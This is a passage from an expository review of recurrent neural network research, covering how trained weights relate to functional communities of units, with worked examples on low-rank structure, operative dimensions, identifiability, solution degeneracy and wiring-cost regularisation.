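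In Lu and Bassett's reservoir, each of the three columns of W_in plays the role of m, and each of the three rows of W_out plays the role of n. Training can adjust only W_out. The overlaps between these columns and rows do not determine the reservoir's behaviour as simply as in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's theory, which assumes that the low-rank part of the connectivity is uncorrelated with the random part. Training violates this assumption because it fits W_out to activity that W helped to produce. The signal fed back through W_in can pass through W several times before it reaches the read-out, and these indirect routes also affect the behaviour. The theory explains what kind of change training makes to a reservoir, but predicting the two attractors also requires W.

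### Groups of units defined by their weights

The rank limits how many collective variables like κ a network has, but it doesn't determine how those variables can interact. That also depends on whether the units fall into groups with different weights, as Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) show in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*. They treat each unit as a point whose coordinates are its entries in m, n and the input weights. A population is a cluster of points that follow the same multivariate normal distribution.

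A network with a single population centred on zero has at most two stable resting states, whatever its rank. With enough populations, a large network of rank R can approximate any system of R variables over a bounded range, provided its squashing function is not a polynomial.

Populations add this flexibility because each has its own average gain, the slope of the squashing function averaged over its units. To find the effective strength of an influence on a collective variable, we multiply each population's share of the units by its overlap and its gain, then add the results across populations. Suppose a network with two equal populations has to accumulate signal A in one context and signal B in another. The input weights for A have an overlap of 2 with n in the first population and 0 in the second, and the reverse holds for B. If a cue saturates the second population so that its gain falls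 from 1 to 0.1, while the first population's gain stays at 1, the effective strength is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 for A and 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1 for B. A cue that saturates the first population instead swaps the two values. With only one population, the same gain would multiply both strengths, so changing it could not strengthen one signal relative to the other.

These populations differ from functional communities. In a population centred on zero, about half of the units have a positive entry in m and half a negative one, so the two halves move in opposite directions when κ fluctuates. Modularity maximisation would tend to separate them, and might combine each half with units from the other population that move the same way. The resulting communities would cut across the populations that make the computation possible.

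Ostojic and Fusi describe a similar mismatch in feed-forward networks trained on the same kind of context-dependent task. The solution depends on the initial strength of the output weights. If they are strong, training changes mainly the read-out, and the units keep their random mixtures of responses to the two signals. Clustering units by these responses finds no groups, but the weights still contain two groups, each of which passes a different signal to the output. If the output weights start weak, training also changes the input weights, and the groups appear in the units' responses too. Ostojic and Fusi conclude that the task requires groups in the weights, whereas groups in the activity depend on the details of training. They report similar results for low-rank recurrent networks.

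This is good evidence that weights can reveal an organisation that one kind of activity analysis misses. In the feed-forward example, the contextual cues switch one group on and the other off, so correlations across both contexts could still separate the groups, though correlations within one context would probably miss them.

### Finding the part of the weights that a network uses

Full training usually produces a high-rank weight matrix, to which low-rank theory does not directly apply. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, asked whether a small part of such a matrix is enough for the network to perform its task. They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units to accumulate whichever of two signals a cue selects, and another 20 to produce sine waves of a requested frequency.

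They first tried singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size, but it gave no compact description. In one example network for each task, they had to keep the 88 and 86 largest pieces to hold the error to no more than four times the original, which was their criterion for preserving performance. Adding pieces did not steadily improve performance. A network rebuilt from 60 pieces worked well on certain trials, but adding the 61st made it choose the wrong answer on those trials. That piece slightly changed the activity near the start of the trial, which sent it towards the wrong endpoint.

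Krause and colleagues therefore ranked directions by their effect on activity. To remove a direction a from the output of the recurrent weights, where a is a list of 100 numbers of length 1, they replace W with

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

They run the original and altered networks for one step from the same state and measure the distance between the resulting states. At each of more than 100 states along the network's usual trajectories, they find the directions whose removal produces the largest distance. They then combine these directions into one ranked list of what they call operative dimensions. They use a similar procedure to rank the directions of activity that the recurrent weights respond to.

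| Needed to preserve performance | Accumulating a signal | Producing sine waves |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular pieces (example networks) | 88 | 86 |
| Operative dimensions of the weights' output | 15 | 29 |
| Operative dimensions of the weights' input | 27 | 41 |

A network rebuilt from these dimensions also follows nearly the same trajectories as the original, so it reaches the right answer in the same way. In the accumulation task, the dimensions for the two contexts overlapped only weakly. A network rebuilt from the dimensions for one context performed poorly in the other, whereas a network rebuilt from the dimensions for one choice performed fairly well on the other choice. Krause and colleagues could not see this organisation by inspecting the weight matrix or individual units directly.

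Let r be the list of the units' tanh outputs at some state. Removing direction a changes the next state by an amount proportional to aᵀW r, which is largest when a points along W r, the total recurrent input at that state. Removing a direction at right angles to W r has no effect at that state. The operative dimensions of the weights' output are therefore the main directions in which the recurrent input varies over the sampled states. A network has few of them if its activity stays within a small region of the possible states, and Krause and colleagues note that their number is closely tied to the dimensionality of the activity.

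A small number of operative dimensions therefore isn't enough to show that a network has learned, because an untrained network can also have low-dimensional activity. In these networks, fewer than ten dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variance in activity before training. The method also can't work from weights alone. When Krause and colleagues sampled random states instead of states along the trajectories, the same number of dimensions gave much worse performance. Similarly, Tanner and colleagues' comparison of Jacobian rows worked better along trajectories than near fixed points.

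A different approach divides the weights using only W, then tests the parts by removing them. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) uses the Schur decomposition, W = Q T Qᵀ. The columns of Q are orthogonal patterns of activity. The diagonal of T contains numbers and 2-by-2 blocks that describe how each pattern, or pair of patterns, sustains itself or rotates. The remaining entries, above the diagonal, are one-way couplings through which later patterns influence earlier ones.

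Dräger orders the patterns by how well they sustain themselves. Patterns whose eigenvalue magnitude is at least 90% of the largest form a leading group, and the others form a remainder. The couplings fall into three blocks: within the leading group, within the remainder, and from the remainder to the leading group. Dräger sets a block to zero, converts T back to get an altered W, and tests it with the original input and read-out weights.

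In one task, a network receives eight symbols, each made up of eight values of 1 or −1, and has to replay them repeatedly without further input. One network of 72 units did this with an accuracy of 1.00 over 128 symbols, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Couplings removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Within the remainder | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.876 |
| From the remainder to the leading group | 0.639 |
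| All three blocks | 0.624 |

The blocks have very different sizes. The leading group contains 64 patterns, the same as the number of values the network has to store, and only eight patterns fall outside it. Those eight have at most 28 couplings among themselves, but 512 to the leading group. So the harmless lesion was also by far the smallest, and removing 28 randomly chosen couplings might have been harmless too. In a second network, which Dräger trained under a constraint that favours patterns without one-way couplings, the blocks outside the leading group were almost empty, and removing couplings did not affect accuracy.

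The result also depends on the task. Dräger trained three networks of 64 units on each of three other tasks and measured the error as a fraction of the variance in the correct output, so always producing the average would score 1. Removing the couplings within the remainder, which had been harmless in the copying network, raised the error by 2.08 in networks trained to produce sine waves and by 0.94 in those trained to accumulate a selected signal. In networks trained to remember three binary values, it raised the error by only 0.05, while removing the couplings from the remainder to the leading group raised it by 0.09.

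The Schur decomposition therefore gives a reproducible way to divide the weights, but identifying the important parts still requires running each altered network on its task. Dräger also acknowledges that removing a block may be harmless only because the network's activity never reaches the patterns that block connects. Testing this would require comparing the removed couplings with the recorded activity, which would bring the method closer to that of Krause and colleagues.

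### Translating a read-out into an equation

A reservoir's read-out can also be written as a formula. Kim and Bassett (2022), in *A Neural Programming Language for the Reservoir Computer*, approximate each unit's activity as a polynomial in the inputs and their rates of change. They work out how the reservoir responds to small deviations from a resting state and a typical input, and collect the coefficients in a matrix R with one row per unit and one column per term. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activities, so its coefficients are W_out R.

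A reservoir with two units and no recurrent connections shows how this works. Both units receive a signal s with weight 1, and their biases are 0.5 and −0.5. For small s,

x₁ = tanh(s + 0.5) ≈ 0.462 + 0.786s − 0.363s²

x₂ = tanh(s − 0.5) ≈ −0.462 + 0.786s + 0.363s²

Suppose training produces read-out weights of −1.376 and 1.376. These are hard to interpret on their own, but multiplying them by the coefficients gives an output of about s² − 1.27, so the reservoir squares its input and subtracts a constant. This approximation holds only near the chosen input. If we add the constant back, the output at s = 0.3 is 0.086, close to the true square of 0.09, but at s = 1 it is 0.66 instead of 1.

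Kim and Bassett mostly use the method in reverse, choosing the coefficients they want and solving for the read-out without training data. They programmed reservoirs this way to rotate a chaotic signal, act as logic gates and play a simple version of the video game Pong. They also stored four chaotic systems in one reservoir with a single read-out, using constant control inputs to select between them. Each control input moves the reservoir to a different resting state, where the units have different polynomials, so the same read-out weights produce a different equation. They later applied the translation to a reservoir that had been trained on data to remove the slow parts of a signal, and the recovered coefficients closely matched those of the true filter.

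The offsets of 10 and −10 in Lu and Bassett's experiment resemble these control inputs. One could translate the single read-out into two equations by expanding their reservoir around the average Lorenz input and again around the average Rössler input. Each equation would predict the next value of the signal from earlier values, and once the output is fed back, that prediction is the rule the reservoir follows. The equations would describe what the reservoir learned much more directly than a list of communities does.

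However, the equations might not look like the original ones. Successive values on an attractor depend strongly on each other, so quite different formulas can predict the next value equally well along the learned path. The approximation also requires a stable resting state at each offset and activity that stays close enough to it. The input changes by only about 0.05 per unit, which should help keep the activity close, but the recurrent connections can amplify the change.

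A read-out's meaning also depends on the reservoir it belongs to. Terasaki, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Programming Spintronic Reservoir Computing*, extended the method to a simulated reservoir of 1,024 magnetic memory elements. They programmed a read-out to generate a chaotic sequence while the memory held one pattern. When the memory held a different pattern, the same read-out produced another attractor that they had not programmed.

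Terasaki and colleagues also calculate which formulas a reservoir can express, using the matrix R⁺R, where R⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of R. If R⁺R is the identity matrix, the read-out can set every coefficient independently. Non-zero entries off the diagonal mean that some coefficients depend on each other. In the two-unit reservoir above, for example, the read-out can't produce s² without also subtracting 1.27. This calculation needs the reservoir's equations and a choice of typical inputs, but no recorded activity.

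### Which patterns of activity are easy to produce?

Another way to analyse the weights is to ask which patterns of activity they favour. Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, define the cost of a pattern as the least input energy that can drive the network to it from rest in a fixed time. Near a resting state, small deviations z follow dz/dt = K z + u, where K describes how the units influence one another and u is the input to each unit. Over one unit of time, the cost of a pattern q is

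cost = qᵀ G⁻¹ q, where G = ∫₀¹ exp(Ks) exp(Kᵀs) ds

If K is symmetric, each of its eigenvectors is a pattern that takes an input energy of 2λ/(e^(2λ) − 1) to produce, where λ is its eigenvalue. A pattern that fades slowly (λ = −0.1) takes 1.1, and one that fades quickly (λ = −2) takes 4.1, because the input has to offset faster decay.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the idea on a model of the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, in which a bump of activity moves around a ring of 25 units. Shifting the bump along the ring, as the circuit does when the fly turns, had the lowest cost of any change. They then trained ten recurrent networks of 64 units on each of five decision tasks and calculated the costs from the recurrent weights throughout training. All patterns had similar costs at first, but the spread grew steadily in all five tasks.

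The fly result is the more informative of the two because it identifies a particular computation. The growing spread in costs shows that training changed the weights, but it may not show that they became specialised. If K were zero, every pattern would have a cost of exactly 1, and larger weights generally spread the costs out, even if they are random. Shuffling the trained weights and recalculating the costs would separate the effect of their arrangement from the effect of their size. In a reservoir, the same calculation on W would show no change, so one would have to use the closed-loop matrix.

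The costs also depend on an assumption about the input. Kulkarni and colleagues let it reach every unit independently, whereas the trained networks receive their signals through a limited number of channels. G is the covariance matrix the units would have if independent noise drove them for one unit of time. The low-cost patterns are those this noise would excite most strongly, and rescaling G would give a prediction of functional connectivity. The cost analysis is therefore closely related to the covariance formula for linear networks, but it assumes independent noise instead of the task's real input.

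### What the methods need besides the weights

| Method | Weights it uses | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps (Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic) | low-rank part and input weights | strength of the random part, and no correlation with it |
| Operative dimensions (Krause and colleagues) | recurrent weights | states along the task's trajectories |
| Schur couplings (Dräger) | recurrent weights | a test of each altered network on the task |
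| Polynomial translation (Kim and Bassett) | all weights and biases | a typical input and activity that stays near a resting state |
| Costs (Kulkarni and colleagues) | recurrent weights | a resting state and an assumption about where input enters |

For a self-running reservoir, the items in the last column are not really extra information, because anyone who has the closed-loop matrix and the biases can run the reservoir to produce its states. But it is hard to know which starting states to use. A run that begins near the Lorenz attractor may never reach the Rössler attractor, and there is no general way to tell from the matrix how many attractors remain to be found. If a network needs an outside signal, its weights also do not specify which signals it will receive.

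Combining the weights with recorded states allows a sharper test of Lu and Bassett's reservoir. One could find the operative dimensions of its closed-loop matrix separately for states on the Lorenz and Rössler attractors, then rebuild the matrix from one set at a time. If the Lorenz dimensions were enough to sustain the Lorenz attractor but not the Rössler attractor, the two tasks would rely on different parts of the same fixed weights, regardless of the communities found in the correlations.

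## Can different weights produce the same activity?

Many different weight matrices can produce exactly the same activity, and so the same functional connectivity. This is because a network visits only some of its possible states, and its activity depends only on how the weights act on those states. Separately trained networks also show degeneracy, meaning that many weight settings perform the same task, often with different activity. Both facts limit what we can conclude about the weights from functional connectivity, or about a task from one trained network.

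### States the network never visits

Suppose a network with recurrent weights W passes through the states x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. Now add to W a matrix Δ for which Δ x(t) = 0 at every one of those states. Then

(W + Δ) x(t) = W x(t) + Δ x(t) = W x(t)

so every unit receives the same total input as before, and the next state is the same. If both networks start from the same state, their whole recordings are identical, and so are their correlations and communities. The reverse also holds. Because tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, two matrices that produce the same activity with the same input weights and biases must differ by a matrix of this kind.

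The activity can leave W largely undetermined. Adding Δ to W preserves the activity if each row of Δ is orthogonal to every visited state. If those states span k of the N dimensions, Δ has N(N − k) degrees of freedom. In a network of 100 units whose activity spans 10 dimensions, the activity puts 1,000 independent constraints on the 10,000 weights, which leaves 9,000 degrees of freedom.

In the simplest case, units 1 and 2 always have equal activity, and both connect to unit 3. Raising one of these two weights and lowering the other by the same amount leaves unit 3's input unchanged, so the network's activity stays the same.

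| Weight from unit 1 | Weight from unit 2 | Input to unit 3 when both have activity x | Input after deleting unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | x | 0.5x |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | x | 0.1x |
| 2 | −1 | x | −x |

Recordings of the intact network are the same in all three settings, so the correlations do not determine even the sign of a weight. Units 1 and 2 correlate perfectly in each setting, but deleting unit 1 has a different effect each time. Deleting both units removes the same input, x, in all three settings, so the effect of deleting a whole group of units with equal activity is more predictable here than the effect of deleting one member.

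In a real network, Δ x(t) is rarely exactly zero, because tanh gives the activity a small component in nearly every dimension. A weight change that acts only on directions the network hardly uses therefore still alters the activity a little, and the network's dynamics can then shrink or amplify the difference. Krause and colleagues saw both outcomes in the networks they rebuilt from parts of the weights.

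*Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) proves how much a recording determines about a linear network dx/dt = A x + B u, where u is a known input. The paper defines a visible subspace that contains the starting state, the directions in which the input pushes the activity, and every direction that A produces from those. All matrices that fit a sufficiently varied recording agree on this subspace, so the recording completely determines the dynamics within it. The matrices can differ arbitrarily outside it, which again leaves n(n − k) free numbers for n units and k visible dimensions. Recordings from other starting states narrow the choice further if they reach new directions.

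Sparse wiring can also prevent weights from being identified from activity. Mathematicians had shown that a single trajectory is enough to identify almost any linear system with a dense matrix and no input or noise. In *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025) show that when the share of non-zero entries in a large random n × n matrix falls below about ln(n)/n, the matrix very likely cannot be identified from any single trajectory. For 2,000 units the threshold is 0.38%, or about eight connections per unit. Lu and Bassett's reservoir has about 40, so sparsity alone would probably not make its weights unidentifiable, although the theorem does not cover networks with tanh and an input. Casolo and colleagues also note that noise often makes a system easier to identify, because it can push the activity in every direction.

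### Inputs can replace recurrent connections

If the input weights can change too, even more networks share the same activity. Lu and Bassett's reservoir is an example. With an ideal read-out, W_out x(t) = s(t), so for any number a

W x(t) + W_in s(t) = (W + a W_in W_out) x(t) + (1 − a) W_in s(t)

The external signal drives the reservoir when a = 0, and the reservoir runs on its own output when a = 1. At values in between, the network takes part of its signal from outside and generates the rest. All of these networks can follow the same path, though they may respond differently to a disturbance, so functional connectivity cannot show how much of the activity comes from the input. Ulusarslan and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes that no weighted sum of the recorded activity reproduces the input.

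Neuroscientists face this problem whenever they have not measured the inputs to a brain area. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* describes a model of motor cortex in which the researchers inferred the recurrent connections and the external inputs together. The solutions that fitted the recorded dynamics about equally well ranged from networks with no recurrent connections to networks with strong connections specific to the direction of movement.

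More detailed statistics can sometimes distinguish between networks whose simpler activity statistics match. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, researchers fitted a model to recorded covariances and found a recurrent strength of 0.82, where 1 would make the network unstable. They then lowered it to 0.1 and roughly tripled the uncorrelated external input. The variances and the average covariance stayed the same, but another statistic of the covariances no longer matched the data.

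Two networks can also have the same functional connectivity when their activity differs, because correlations between units at the same time step don't capture the order of events. Take two linear units that each receive independent noise of variance 1 at every step. In the first network, each unit has a connection of 0.8 to itself and none to the other. In the second, the only connections are a weight of 0.8 from unit 1 to unit 2 and a weight of −0.8 from unit 2 to unit 1. In both networks, each unit has a variance of about 2.8 and the correlation between the units is zero. Correlating each unit with the other's activity one step earlier gives 0 in the first network, but in the second it gives 0.8 for unit 2 and −0.8 for unit 1.

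Activity can still sometimes show that a connection must exist. If unit 3 has no external input or bias and becomes active when only unit 1 is active, the weight from unit 1 to unit 3 cannot be zero. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks (2020)* generalises this reasoning. For networks whose units respond in proportion to their input above a threshold, it gives all the weight matrices that produce a chosen set of steady responses, and conditions that guarantee a non-zero connection between two neurons.

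### Inferring connections from correlations

Algorithms that infer connections from activity have to "explain away" correlations that come from shared input. If units 1 and 2 are correlated only because unit 3 drives both, a good algorithm should infer no connection between them.

In 2020 Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete tested such algorithms on simulated networks whose connections they knew. The neurons form a ring, and each has the same Mexican-hat pattern of outgoing weights (Medical Xpress, *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits*, 2020). A single number scales all the recurrent weights, so Das and Fiete could keep the same wiring while moving the network from weak recurrence, which suits sensory processing, to strong recurrence, which can support memory.

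When the weights were strong, the recurrent connections generated their own patterns of activity, and the algorithms inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. A wide range of algorithms made this error, even with unlimited data from every neuron. Das and Fiete trace the errors to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model the algorithm assumes. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) reports that the algorithms typically infer too many connections.

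A three-unit example shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose the activity of unit 3, x₃, fluctuates slowly and is normally distributed with variance 1. Units 1 and 2 are not connected to each other, and each has activity tanh(2x₃) plus private noise of variance 0.01. A linear regression that predicts unit 1 from the other two gives unit 2 a weight of about 0.91 and unit 3 only 0.06. Units 1 and 2 depend on x₃ through the same curve, so unit 2 predicts unit 1 much better than a linear function of x₃ does. A longer recording makes the estimates of these weights more precise but doesn't correct them. If the regression used tanh(2x₃) instead of x₃, the weight for unit 2 would be zero.

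Das and Fiete also propose a remedy, which is to record the network far from equilibrium, after a simple suppressive input (Fiete Lab, *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution*, 2020). With enough such data, they write, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated algorithms applied to ordinary recordings. This is probably because a strongly recurrent network spends most of its time in a few patterns, and suppressing it moves the activity into states where neurons that usually rise and fall together can differ.

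Connections can be inferred well from activity when the model fits the network. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* describes a method that models each neuron's spikes as a response to the earlier spikes of all the others. In a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons with balanced excitation and inhibition, it misclassified fewer than 1% of the connections under ideal conditions, and the error stayed low under less ideal ones. The risk of inferring the wrong connections is greatest in networks with strong recurrence, which include many networks trained to remember or accumulate information.

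### Networks that differ only when they learn

Further training can also expose differences between networks that otherwise behave identically. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, study linear networks in which all the recurrent feedback passes through one weighted sum. Four lists of N numbers describe such a network: m carries the input to the units, v forms the weighted sum, u sends it back, and z produces the output. With h for the units' activity and x for the input signal,

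dh/dt = −h + u (v·h)/N + m x, y = (z·h)/N

If the activity starts at zero, it is always a mixture of two patterns:

h(t) = κ_m(t) m + κ_u(t) u

The latent coordinates κ_m and κ_u depend only on the input and the overlaps v·m/N and v·u/N. The output also depends on z·m/N and z·u/N. These four overlaps therefore determine how the network responds to any input. Six other numbers have no effect on the output: the overlaps m·u/N and z·v/N, and the average squared entry of each of m, u, v and z.

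Ger and Barak built two networks with the same first four numbers but different values among the other six. The networks had identical latent coordinates and outputs, and adding noise to the input did not make them differ. Ger and Barak then trained both networks on the same new task, smoothing a noisy signal. The outputs soon diverged, and one network's error plateaued but the other's did not.

The six hidden numbers matter because training changes the individual weights, and how much those changes affect an overlap depends on the size of the lists. For example, z·m/N responds to its own gradient at a rate proportional to the average squared entry of m plus that of z. If both averages are 1, adding a list orthogonal to both m and u can raise z's average squared entry to 4 without changing the output. The sum then rises from 2 to 5, so z·m/N responds 2.5 times as fast.

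It would be wrong to conclude that two networks with the same latent coordinates have the same functional connectivity. Each unit mixes κ_m and κ_u in proportions given by its own entries in m and u, so the correlations depend on those entries too. Two networks of four units, a, b, c and d, show how far apart they can be under a slowly changing input x:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
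| u | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| v | 0.6, 0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 1.2, 0, 0, −1.2 |
| z | 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0, −0.8 |
| Overlaps of v with m and u | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Overlaps of z with m and u | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Activity of a, b, c, d | 2.5x, 2.5x, −2.5x, −2.5x | 2.5x, −0.5x, 0.5x, −2.5x |
| Output | x | x |
| Communities | {a, b} and {c, d} | {a, c} and {b, d} |

The two networks give the same output for every input and have the same latent coordinates, but their communities differ. Here the communities reflect how each network spreads its computation over the units, which does not affect what it computes.

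Networks can also have the same functional connectivity but learn differently. If they have the same m and u, and their v and z differ only in directions orthogonal to both, each unit has the same activity in every network. The activity is always a combination of m and u, so this is another case where the weights differ only in how they act on states the networks never visit.

The hidden numbers can preserve a record of earlier training. Ger and Barak simulated 20 nonlinear networks that first learned one of two tasks and then all learned a third. In nonlinear networks, m·u/N and the sizes of m and u do affect the output, which leaves three hidden numbers. After Ger and Barak added a little noise to all the values, a classifier could still identify a network's first task from the hidden numbers, but it performed at chance when given the numbers that determine the output. Their theory covers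 rank-one weights without a random part, and the nonlinear version also assumes very large networks with normally distributed weights, so it does not apply directly to Lu and Bassett's reservoir.

### What varies between training runs

Researchers usually encounter degeneracy when they train the same kind of network several times from different random initial weights. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Huang, Singh and colleagues measured it in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks: remembering binary values, producing sine waves, comparing two pulses across a delay, and tracking position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks in each setting and stopped training each one at a fixed error, so that all performed about equally well.

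They compared the networks at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the error varied between networks. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from its recent states, then measured the distance between each pair of rules after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For weights, they measured the distance between each pair of recurrent matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible, since the numbering of units is arbitrary.

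| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | falls | rises | falls |
| More feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Larger network | falls | falls | falls |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | falls | falls | falls |

In feature learning, training reshapes the network's internal responses. A reservoir computer does no feature learning because it relies on the random responses it started with. Harder tasks require more feature learning, which moves the weights further from their starting values. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on harder tasks have more similar dynamics but more dissimilar weights. Networks trained to predict a chaotic system showed the same effects on dynamics and weights.

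The results for weights need careful interpretation because the distance between two matrices depends on the size of their entries as well as their pattern. If every weight doubles, so does the distance. Feature learning may increase the distance partly by making the weights larger, and the penalties may reduce it partly by making them smaller. To compare networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues divide the distance by the number of weights, N². But the distance between two unrelated random matrices grows in proportion to N times the typical size of a weight, so the result would shrink as N grows unless the typical weight grew in proportion to N. Rescaling each matrix to the same overall size before comparing them would show whether the patterns become more alike.

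The findings on dynamics may not extend to functional connectivity. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues compare the networks with a method that matches directions in their activity and treats each moment separately. By this measure, the four changes did not have the same consistent effects. Functional connectivity, like this method, ignores the order of events, so networks with similar dynamics could still have quite different correlations.

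### One task, several mechanisms

On some tasks, even the dynamics can vary between training runs. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 networks on each of three tasks that involve timing or comparing pulses. The solutions fell into a few types. In one task, some networks stored the size of a pulse by settling near a fixed point, and others by oscillating in a way that depended on the size. Both types performed well on the training trials, but larger pulses and longer delays made the oscillations visible in the output.

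Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, studied which units work together, so their study is especially relevant to communities. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms in response to a brief pulse. The output was the unweighted average of all units, so training could not change the read-out to favour particular units.

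The networks used three mechanisms to switch between rhythms, often in combination. Some switches activated a different group of units. Others kept much the same group but shifted its average activity, which changed the slopes of tanh and so the speed of the oscillation. In others, the units kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to each other, so that some frequencies cancelled in the average. The mechanism used for a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run. In all 20 networks, the units most active in the slowest rhythm formed a largely separate group, but the way the other three rhythms shared units differed between networks.

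A mechanism that appears in every training run may not be the only one that works. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks to accumulate whichever of two signals a cue selects. Whatever their starting weights, all 40 stored the total along lines of fixed points, one line for each cue. Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with a penalty for activity that could linearly predict an earlier network's activity. The new network performed the same task with oscillations and did not use fixed points to store the total. The agreement among the 40 networks therefore reflects the training method's bias toward simple solutions.

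The solution can also depend on what training rewards besides performance on the task. In Qian and Pehlevan (2026), *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, a linear network has to reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay. If training penalizes large weights, the best solution has rank one and holds the value in a single steady pattern. If training penalizes activity, the best solutions have high rank. They pass the value along a chain of patterns, keeping it weak during the delay and amplifying it just in time for the output.

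In the chain-like solutions, the patterns with the most variance are not the ones that most influence the output. The activity has only a few effective dimensions, even though the weights have many. If each unit takes part in several of these patterns, the correlations between units would mainly reflect the strongest patterns and could miss the faint ones that carry the memory. Qian and Pehlevan found that requiring the network to resist noise weakens this effect, because amplifying a faint signal also amplifies the noise.

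Under standard training, the general type of dynamics, such as a line of fixed points, usually varies least from one run to the next. Individual weights vary much more, and communities fall somewhere in between. We can compare communities across networks only by what they do, because unit 12 in one network has no counterpart in another. Some features do recur, such as the communities that follow the evidence for each answer in Tanner and colleagues' judgement task. But the communities in those networks also depended on the starting input weights, so part of the structure comes from the initialisation. Researchers who find communities in one network need to look for them in networks trained from different starting weights before attributing them to the task.

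## Can training make the weights match the functional communities?

Ordinary training often produces functional communities that have no counterpart in the recurrent weights. Researchers can bring the two closer by adding a penalty to the task loss. Some penalise long connections, and others penalise information shared between groups of units. Researchers can also build modules into the wiring first and then test whether the modules take on different functions.

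### Why a task does not require a match

A task loss measures only errors in the output, so two networks that produce the same output have the same loss. Suppose units a and b both receive a signal p, while c and d both receive an unrelated signal q. Each unit also has a recurrent weight of 0.4 from itself and 0.4 from the other unit in its pair, which helps each pair retain its signal. The functional communities are {a, b} and {c, d}, and all the recurrent weights are within them.

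Now suppose a and b each also receive a weight of 1 from c and −1 from d, and c and d each receive a weight of 1 from a and −1 from b. If a and b start with equal activity, and so do c and d, each pair stays equal and the inputs from the new weights cancel. The activity, correlations and output are the same as before, but most of the weight now runs between the communities. If we add up the absolute weights between each pair of units and ignore self-connections, the modularity of this partition falls from 0.5 to −0.33.

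A penalty on the size of the weights favours the first network over the second. L1 regularisation adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and that sum is 3.2 in the first network and 11.2 in the second. L2 regularisation uses the squared weights instead, and their sum is also smaller in the first network. Both penalties can therefore bring the weights closer to the functional communities by removing connections that contribute nothing. But neither penalises a useful connection more for running between communities.

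Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) conjecture in *Seeing is Believing* that brains are much more modular than artificial networks because they lack a symmetry that artificial networks have. Renumbering the units in a layer of an artificial network, and moving their weights with them, changes neither the loss nor the most popular penalties. In a brain, a connection between distant neurons takes more energy and space than one between neighbours, so each neuron's position matters. The symmetry explains why training doesn't favour placing similar units side by side, but it doesn't explain a lack of communities in W, because renumbering the units doesn't change the modularity of the weights either.

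### Charging for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark's method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every unit a position and charges for each connection according to its length. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied it to a recurrent network that learned the 20 tasks of Yang and colleagues. They placed 400 recurrent units on a 20-by-20 grid and trained the network to minimise

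loss = task error + λ [ Σ |all weights and biases| + A Σ_ij D_ij |W_ij| ]

Here D_ij is the distance between units i and j, measured along the rows and columns of the grid. The first sum is ordinary L1 regularisation, and A sets the strength of the additional distance penalty. In their main example, λ is 0.00001 and A is 1. If the grid's sides have length 1, a connection between neighbours adds 1.05 times its absolute weight to the bracket, and one between opposite corners adds 2.9 times its absolute weight.

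Gradient descent alone can leave long connections in place. Moving a unit's role to another part of the grid would require weakening connections that the network is using while building replacements, which would temporarily raise the error. The method therefore also swaps units at regular intervals (every 200 training steps in several of the original experiments). It ranks the units by the total absolute weight of their connections, then swaps the position of each top-ranked unit with that of whichever unit reduces the wiring cost most, if any swap reduces it. Both units keep their connections, so the output does not change.

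For example, suppose four units are arranged in a line in the order a, c, b, d, and the only connections are between a and b and between c and d, each with a weight of 1. Each connection has length 2, so the wiring cost is 4. Swapping c and b halves the cost to 2. The swap doesn't change the modularity of the weights, because it changes where the units are but not which ones connect.

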